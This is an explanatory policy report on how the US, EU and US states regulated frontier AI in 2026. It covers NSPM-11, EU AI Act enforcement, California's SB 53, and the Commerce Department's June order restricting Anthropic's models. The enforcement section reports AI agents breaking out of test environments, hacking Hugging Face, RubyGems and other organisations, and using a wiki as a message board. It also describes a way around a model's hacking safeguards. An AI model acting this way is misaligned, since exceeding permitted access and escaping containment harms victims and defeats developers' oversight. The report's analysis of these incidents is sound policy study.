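Trump signed this memorandum, usually shortened to NSPM-11, on June 5. It covers the AI that the military and intelligence agencies buy and use. The text, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four "pillars":

- *Adoption*: get the most advanced models to national security staff without delay.
- *Adaptation*: use commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers.
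- *Assurance*: make sure that the AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.
- *Accountability*: keep commanders responsible for its lawful use, and don't use it for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to what the EU Code means by avoiding loss of control, but here the government has to check for controllability before it adopts a system.

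By September 3, officials had to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, plan for more computing power and a test range, and issue a classified annex. By October 3, they had to develop partnerships to protect leading AI companies from theft and distillation attacks, draft a strategy for managing AI risk, and submit standard methods for testing AI. The test methods could matter well beyond the military, because there is no agreed way yet to measure whether a model is dangerous. But the White House reviews the methods first, and officials have to publish them only "where appropriate".

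Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is meant to stop a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of a war. But it could cause trouble for a careful developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its model and wants to withdraw the model everywhere at once, because the developer would have to get permission first.

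NSPM-11 also replaced a memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. In it, Biden told the Energy Department to build up classified testing for nuclear and radiological risks, and asked for a plan to test for chemical and biological ones. The public text of Trump's memorandum gives no agency a comparable task, though the classified annex might. CAISI can still test for these dangers, but nothing published in NSPM-11 or Executive Order 14409 requires it to.

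Agencies have some leverage over companies through their contracts. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it permits exceptions of up to a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum mentions agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. Those companies have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the government even where cooperation is voluntary.

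### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is meant to consult groups including consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies.

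Its main known result is the timetable for the accord that six companies signed in September. By December 31, each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls, as Stan reports. The control standards are due by January 31, 2027, but the companies only "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by that date.

All of these deadlines apply to the companies. None requires the task force to publish anything or the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had examined any of its models.

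### The AI Office and the state agencies

In Europe, the AI Office has to handle companies' notifications, read their safety frameworks and model reports, and help the Commission decide which models belong in the systemic-risk category. Its scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or meets the conditions for the category but isn't listed in it. The panel gives the EU a source of evidence other than developers, and the American order has no equivalent.

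The panel is now running. Uuk reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair. He also reports that in November the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement work and on trends in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic are part of the same effort.

California split the work between two agencies with other duties. The Office of Emergency Services, which deals mostly with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, must provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. It must review developers' reports and may review the public's. From January 1, 2027, it must also publish an anonymized summary each year. SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to test a model or to demand the evidence behind a company's summary of internal risks.

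California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions, also by January 1, and must consider whether federal law or guidance uses similar thresholds. That comparison will be hard while the current federal threshold is secret.

New York's new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, takes on its duties the same day. If developers' reports are too vague, the department can make rules requiring more detail, whereas California's agencies would need the legislature to act.

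### Can agencies check what developers tell them?

The main criticism of all these arrangements is that agencies depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee. A developer chooses most of the tests, runs them on its own computers and writes up the results. To challenge those results, an agency needs staff who understand the tests, money to repeat them, and evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

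The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on funds Congress has already approved, and that the Treasury didn't specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order also leaves unclear what resources officials will have to build the benchmark and which organizations should do the technical work. The White House presents Gold Eagle's use of "existing authorities and resources" as a strength. This helped officials start quickly, but they must move staff from other jobs to sort vulnerability reports.

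Agencies may also have too little time for some tests. Access for up to 30 days is probably enough to run a model against simulated company networks many times. It wouldn't be enough for a trial like the one with 153 novices, in which the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. The time limit would matter much more if officials added biological weapons to the order, which now covers only hacking.

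The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about independence. On its reading, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or power company could tell whether it qualifies.

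This proposal is sensible but solves only half of the problem, because the research centers are independent of developers but much less independent of the government. The NSA sponsors one of the listed centers, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be an awkward choice to check the NSA's work. The paper accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable. But a ten-day check would use up a third of the longest access period the order provides for.

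Europe has a similar problem, even though its duties are compulsory. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much compute a company used and how its models performed on tests. A legal right to request information doesn't help an agency much if its staff can't tell whether the answers are true.

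The administration's case for voluntary cooperation starts from the same shortage of expertise. Companies know far more about their models than any agency does, and an engineer who wants to help will explain things that a lawyer answering a legal demand would leave out. In his order, Trump promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and blames "overly burdensome regulation" for stifling innovation. CAISI's access to models without their usual safeguards is good evidence that cooperation can get officials something valuable.

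Another advantage of the newer approach is speed. Biden's Commerce Department had almost 15 months and didn't finish its permanent reporting rule, while Trump's officials say they finished their framework in 60 days. The comparison overstates the advantage, because Commerce had to publish a proposal and consider public comments, and the White House skipped both steps. Still, models change so quickly that a rule that takes 15 months may be out of date by the time it is finished.

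Voluntary testing works best with companies that expect to pass. The Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own testers found. A developer with embarrassing answers has the most reason to stay out, and the order allows it to. The Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep testing voluntary or require it for some models before release. If Congress required testing, it would also have to pay for the testers.

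## Enforcing the definitions in Europe and the US states

In 2026 regulators and campaigners began to use these laws against companies, though nothing close to a catastrophe had happened. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers, and by December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations. In California, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in its safety framework. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was trying to get rid of the state laws.

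### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year after the AI Act's duties began, the AI Office supervised developers mostly through "technical compliance dialogues," which the European Commission still calls its first tool of choice. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, traces these powers to four articles of the Act.

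| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | When it needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Test a model, or have independent experts test it | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary; an order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
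| 101 | Fine the company | After a deliberate or negligent breach |

A company can incur a fine even if its model is perfectly safe, for instance by giving a misleading answer or refusing access to the model. The maximum is the familiar 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million,

the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

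Restricting a model might mean keeping one version or function out of the EU. Withdrawing it stops further supply, and recalling it also takes it away from customers who already have it. A recall is feasible when the model is on the developer's own servers, but impossible once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

Before using Article 93, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. This outcome is more likely than a recall, because officials can enforce the commitments without a long dispute over the evidence.

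The main practical limit on enforcement is staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can order a reduction in systemic risk only after an evaluation, so a shortage of evaluators weakens one of its most useful powers.

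Officials have some outside help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10 and was testing both. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and three ways to report suspected breaches: one for complaints about AI systems that the office supervises, one for whistleblowers, and one for companies that build products on someone else's model. It isn't obvious which one a company should use if a model it doesn't build on has broken into its servers.

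### The incidents that prompted the inquiries

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a popular platform for programmers that hosts AI models and datasets, without authorisation during security testing. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes both disclosures.

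More cases emerged in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Days later, researchers published an account of how OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language, in May. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models.

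These accounts include no reports of deaths or injuries. They interest regulators because they involve loss of control and cyber offence, two of the risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out. An agent that gets into a wiki does little damage, but if the developer had been confident that it couldn't reach the internet, the incident is evidence that the developer may also have misjudged a much larger risk.

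### The Commission's inquiries

Press reports give several dates for the first requests for information, from late August to October, but the Commission's own statements clear up most of the confusion. On August 26 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This fits Mätzler's date of Monday, August 24. A Commission spokesman confirmed on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The September 1 date comes from another Commission statement, made after Virkkunen had posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

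More than 30 of the companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how these providers prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model. Officials also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what the providers do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release.

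OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the providers the Commission wrote to in August. Virkkunen said it had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. In September the Commission still wouldn't say whether either company had received a formal request.

By then the Commission's public tone was sharper. On September 7 it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Austrian wiki. Four days later its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

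Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI's incident report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the agents for weeks before the company confirmed the story. If the incident was serious as the Act defines it, a late report would be much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, because officials would need only the date OpenAI learned of the incident, the date it reported it, and the reason for the gap.

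The Commission demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, and the news agency dpa-AFX was reporting the demands by October 9 (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. On October 9, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

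In a speech in Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the companies. Constantin explains that the security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether any victims were in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". So by early December the Commission had neither opened proceedings nor accused either company of a violation.

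### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

A formal investigation would run into a legal problem because the agents escaped during testing, which the AI Act largely exempts. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

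On the reading that favours the companies, a model still in testing was not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, and a company can't breach a duty about a model the Act doesn't cover. Constantin reports that lawyers made this kind of argument in October.

It also makes sense as policy. Article 55 requires developers to attack their own models to find dangers. A developer that expects a fine whenever such a test goes wrong might run easier tests, and officials would learn less about what the model can do.

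Another part of Article 55 supports the reading that favours the Commission. It requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Mentioning development would be odd if everything before release were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission also begins before release, sometimes before the main training run has started. At least some of the Act's rules must therefore apply to models that aren't on the market yet.

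The companies can answer that a risk can stem from development and appear only after release, for instance if a developer trains a model on bad data and the model gives customers dangerous advice a year later. On that view, the word "development" refers to where companies should look for the causes of a risk, and doesn't bring the laboratory under the Act. This reading of the sentence is reasonable, though it fits less well with the duty to give notice early.

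The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system in its intended use. A developer that meant to keep its agent in a sealed environment wasn't running such a trial, even if the agent entered another company's server. This exception would help the Commission more if the developer had knowingly connected the test to the internet.

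The dispute probably depends on whether the developer was testing a new model or an updated version of one it already sold. Suppose a developer sells a model in the EU, trains it further, and tests the new version before release. The Commission's guidelines treat all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. If the courts accept this, the model was already on the market, and the exemption for testing before release does not clearly apply. If the developer was instead testing a new model, the exemption fits almost exactly.

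| Model in the test | Likely effect of the exemption |
|---|---|
| A version already on sale in the EU | Probably doesn't apply |
| A further-trained version of a model on sale | Disputed; the guidelines favour the Commission |
| A new model that the developer plans to sell | Probably applies to the test, though the duty to give notice still does too |
| A new model for internal research only | Has the strongest claim to the exemption |

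Internal use that isn't testing is a harder case. A developer might let an unreleased model write software or run experiments for months. Article 2(8) covers research and development "regarding" AI models, which plainly includes experiments on the model itself but less clearly includes ordinary work the model does for the company. A recital in the Act suggests that a company's own model doesn't count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. An agent that copies personal data from another organisation could well affect people's rights, so a developer can't rely on the recital with much confidence.

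The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission may not need to establish that. It could accept that the test was exempt and ask what the company did afterwards about the models it was already selling, an approach the Code's rules on near misses would support. A developer that learned in July that its agents could escape a test environment, but kept selling a similar model relying on its old assessment, would have trouble defending that decision as research.

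Timing could also limit any fine. The July disclosures concerned events from before August 2, 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. The companies' duties had applied since August 2025, but a company could argue that it can't be fined for a breach that ended before that power began. The AI Office had also promised signatories some patience during that first year. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued after August 2, such as a flawed risk assessment that a company hadn't corrected by the autumn.

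Even then, Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", which may be why officials asked whether any victims were in the EU. The Austrian wiki is the clearest European connection so far. One European victim wouldn't prove that a risk is systemic, but the duty is to assess possible risks, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for a disaster in Europe.

If the Commission wins this argument, the AI Act will cover much of what happens inside AI laboratories. Otherwise, officials will have to base enforcement on the company's conduct after release and on other laws. Article 2(8) expressly leaves other EU law, including data protection law, in force during testing. A clarification from lawmakers would be better than either result, because a developer should know before starting a dangerous test whether it must tell anyone if the test goes wrong.

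### California's first dispute

The EU's duty is broad but may not apply to tests. That argument wouldn't arise in California, because SB 53 has no exemption for research and covers models still in development. But SB 53 requires little when a test goes wrong, and the state would probably not have received a report about these incidents either, since they apparently injured nobody.

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. In February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had, for the first time, treated a model as having "high" cyber capability under the framework. It released the model without safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by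 deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. According to the Midas Project, the framework required those safeguards once OpenAI treated a model as having high cyber capability.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, as Fortune reported at the time. It argued that its framework required these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The two readings are

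Midas Project: high cyber capability → safeguards required;

OpenAI: high cyber capability AND long-range autonomy → safeguards required.

OpenAI's position has a weakness even on its own reading. The version of the framework then in use, from April 2025, set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, but not for long-range autonomy, which it listed only as a subject for further research. OpenAI was relying on a condition that it had no settled way to measure. However, a company does not necessarily break a promise by measuring something imperfectly.

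The Midas Project can't take OpenAI to court over this, because only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. The attorney general's office declined to tell Fortune whether it was investigating. To win a case, the state would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's framework required the safeguards, then prove that OpenAI didn't follow it. SB 53 doesn't explain how to interpret an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but that rule may not apply to a safety framework, which isn't a contract.

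This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. If a promise has two possible meanings, a developer can follow the less demanding one and argue about the other later. The law limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to describe the developer's thresholds, and a description too vague to apply might not meet that requirement. Lawmakers could discourage vagueness further by instructing courts to resolve any ambiguity against the developer.

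If a court counted the release as one violation, OpenAI would pay at most $1 million, and the amount is supposed to depend on how serious the violation was.

The dispute suggests that publication works as a form of supervision. The Midas Project had no access to OpenAI's computers. It checked the company's published framework against the system card for the new model, which anyone could have done. The New York and Illinois laws will allow the same kind of check once they take effect.

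However, it works only for what developers publish. Their frameworks mostly build on the companies' existing safety policies, and each is structured differently. Anthropic uses thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, while Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, a risk included in the EU's Code but not in California's definition. Readers can compare a company with its own promises far more easily than with its competitors. Incident reports go only to the state, so outsiders have little way of knowing how many there have been until California publishes its first anonymized summary in 2027.

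### The federal attempt to displace state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left the measure out. Trump then signed the order of December 11, 2025, which relies on powers a president can use without Congress.

Besides creating the Justice Department's litigation task force, the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy. It told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, as far as existing law allows. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, both independent agencies, to consider steps that might override state rules.

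To stop California from enforcing SB 53, the Justice Department would still have to win in court, and it has three main arguments.

The order's own theory, that a state law can unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states, looks weak when applied to SB 53. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states, because the law did not discriminate against them. SB 53 also affects companies outside California, but it treats a developer in Texas the same way as one in San Francisco.

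A challenge on free speech grounds is more promising, because a law that makes companies publish reports compels them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. A developer could object that its view of an "acceptable" catastrophic risk is also a contested opinion. The state could answer that test results and security measures are facts about a product, which governments can more easily require companies to disclose. If the challenge succeeded, it would probably end the requirement to publish the framework and risk summaries, but might leave the confidential incident reports in place.

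The remaining argument, that federal law already overrides the state's, has little legal support because no federal statute covers frontier models and Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. An agency could try to create a conflicting rule, but someone would then challenge whether Congress had given that agency power over AI models.

The Justice Department began in April 2026 by joining xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, which concerns unfair decisions in areas like hiring and lending. The case could show how courts view the administration's arguments in general, but it won't settle whether SB 53 survives, because a law about discrimination raises different constitutional questions from a law about reporting catastrophic risks.

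In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House also recommends that Congress pass a law overriding state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States could still protect children, enforce general laws against fraud, and decide how their own agencies use AI. They could not regulate the development of AI models, which the framework treats as a matter of interstate commerce and national security. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are almost entirely about developers, so they would be among the laws most likely to be overridden.

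There is a fair case for a single national law. A model released in California is available in every other state the same day, and a bank in Ohio that uses it gains nothing from three different reporting deadlines. It is also odd for states to write rules about national security. But the burden so far is modest, since a company can comply with both California's law and New York's by meeting the stricter deadline in each case. The larger objection is that overriding these laws without replacing them would leave developers with no legal duty anywhere in the United States to publish a safety framework or to report that they had lost control of a model.

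The Senate draft from September would avoid that gap by replacing the state duties with federal ones. But a clause that displaced all state laws "relating to" AI models might also remove SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers, while a narrower one could leave them in place.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November 2026, and in the Senate they would normally need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

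## Restricting a model without a statutory definition: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were still working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The Commerce Department had already done something similar in June, with a letter to Anthropic. The department relied on export control law, which does not define catastrophic risk or set a test for when an AI model is too dangerous to sell.

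### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval before releasing it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

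The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic late in the afternoon of Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's terms. Anthropic needed a license before it gave either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreign employees in its own offices, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Americans could still have used both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

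The government's reported reason was that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the model's hacking abilities.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the response disproportionate. By its account, the letter gave no details, and officials had described only a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had said at launch that nobody could make safeguards perfect. It argued that if a weakness this small justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new models.

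Officials gave a different account. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the concerns. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention such a request. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts.

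The evidence published since then supports Anthropic's view of how serious the weakness was, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result. It is harder to judge from outside whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request.

The government restored access in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials knew who would be using it.

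The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. It also promised to:

- give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
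- tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Foreign nationals regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, so the lasting change was to the safeguards, not to who could use the model. The ban on foreign nationals appears to have been the legal means the department had for getting a model withdrawn.

### How export control law reaches a model

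The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exporting civilian products and technology that could also serve a foreign military. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this through published rules. BIS can also notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and BIS doesn't publish it.

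BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that these letters often precede a broader public restriction. But letters about chips usually concern particular buyers, while this one covered every foreign national.

The order could apply inside the United States because of a rule on *deemed exports*. If an American company shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer in Texas, the regulations treat that as an export to India, since the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule doesn't apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

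Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power the department had apparently never used before. The regulations also let BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries of concern.

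However, a customer who uses Fable 5 never receives the model. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

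The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could slowly extract the technology from Fable 5's answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, by analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write *source code*, and computers run a translated version called *object code*. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly than object code.

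Another possibility is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify, but a translated email wouldn't. The letter restricted both by restricting the whole model.

The order's worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, because it covers people who pose no obvious risk, such as an accountant in Toronto. Officials could reply that a Chinese or Russian agency would open an account through someone in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that basis to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

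So the department had a fairly good case for controlling the weights, including which foreign employees could handle them, but a weak one for controlling ordinary use.

### Who could review the decision

The department made the decision with little outside input. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through such a review and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI, the department's testing center, does such assessments. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

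Four House members from both parties had sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the section on emerging technologies, whether other models had the same capability, what would get the license requirement lifted, and who would decide. A law with a defined test would have settled most of these questions in advance.

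Going to court is possible but difficult. The Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and can't win just by showing that the decision was unreasonable.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the US government on June 23, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from the company's lawyers. No judge decided whether remote access to a model is an export. This could easily happen again,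 because a shutdown of a few weeks can do a lot of commercial damage and still end before a court rules.

### The letter and Executive Order 14409

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter. The order includes a disclaimer that it authorizes no compulsory licensing or preclearance, but the letter imposed a license requirement. The two can legally coexist because the disclaimer limits only the scheme the order creates, and Lutnick was using a separate statute.

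| | Executive Order 14409 | The June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified cyber threshold, which officials had not yet set | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by name |
| What the developer must do | Nothing; cooperation is voluntary | Get a license before giving any foreign national access |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Text | Public, except the benchmark and threshold | Private, until Bloomberg published it on June 16 |

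The letter changed what "voluntary" review means in practice. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the order's process. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review can be after that. The order says it doesn't require approval before release, but when the ban ended, Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports.

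Cooperating with the government did not protect Anthropic either, if its account, as reported by Reuters, is right. The company submitted Fable 5 for testing and got the government's agreement, but the government restricted the model three days after release.

The dispute in June was about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. The threshold that officials were due to set by August would not have settled it. That threshold is based on a model's ability to hack, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should score much the same because they are one model. A test for such cases would need to cover safeguards as well as capability.

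### Later use of the power

No second letter restricting an AI model had become public by early December 2026. BIS doesn't publish these letters, so a narrower one could exist, but a worldwide shutdown would be hard to hide.

The department may not need to send many such orders. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Anthropic's best model had by then been offline for two weeks, which probably gave the request more weight. OpenAI complained that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people defending computer systems (Axios, *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*, 2026).

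In November BIS issued a public rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. Because the requirement applies to chips, which are clearly exportable goods, the rule does not raise the question that Lutnick's letter raised about models.

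### Discretion or a defined test

The main argument for letting officials act by letter is speed. If a bypass really did enable a public chatbot to hack at an expert level, thousands of people might use it within a day, and no legislature or rule-making agency can respond that fast. The letter reached Anthropic three days after the release. Lutnick could also loosen the restriction two weeks later without anyone amending a law.

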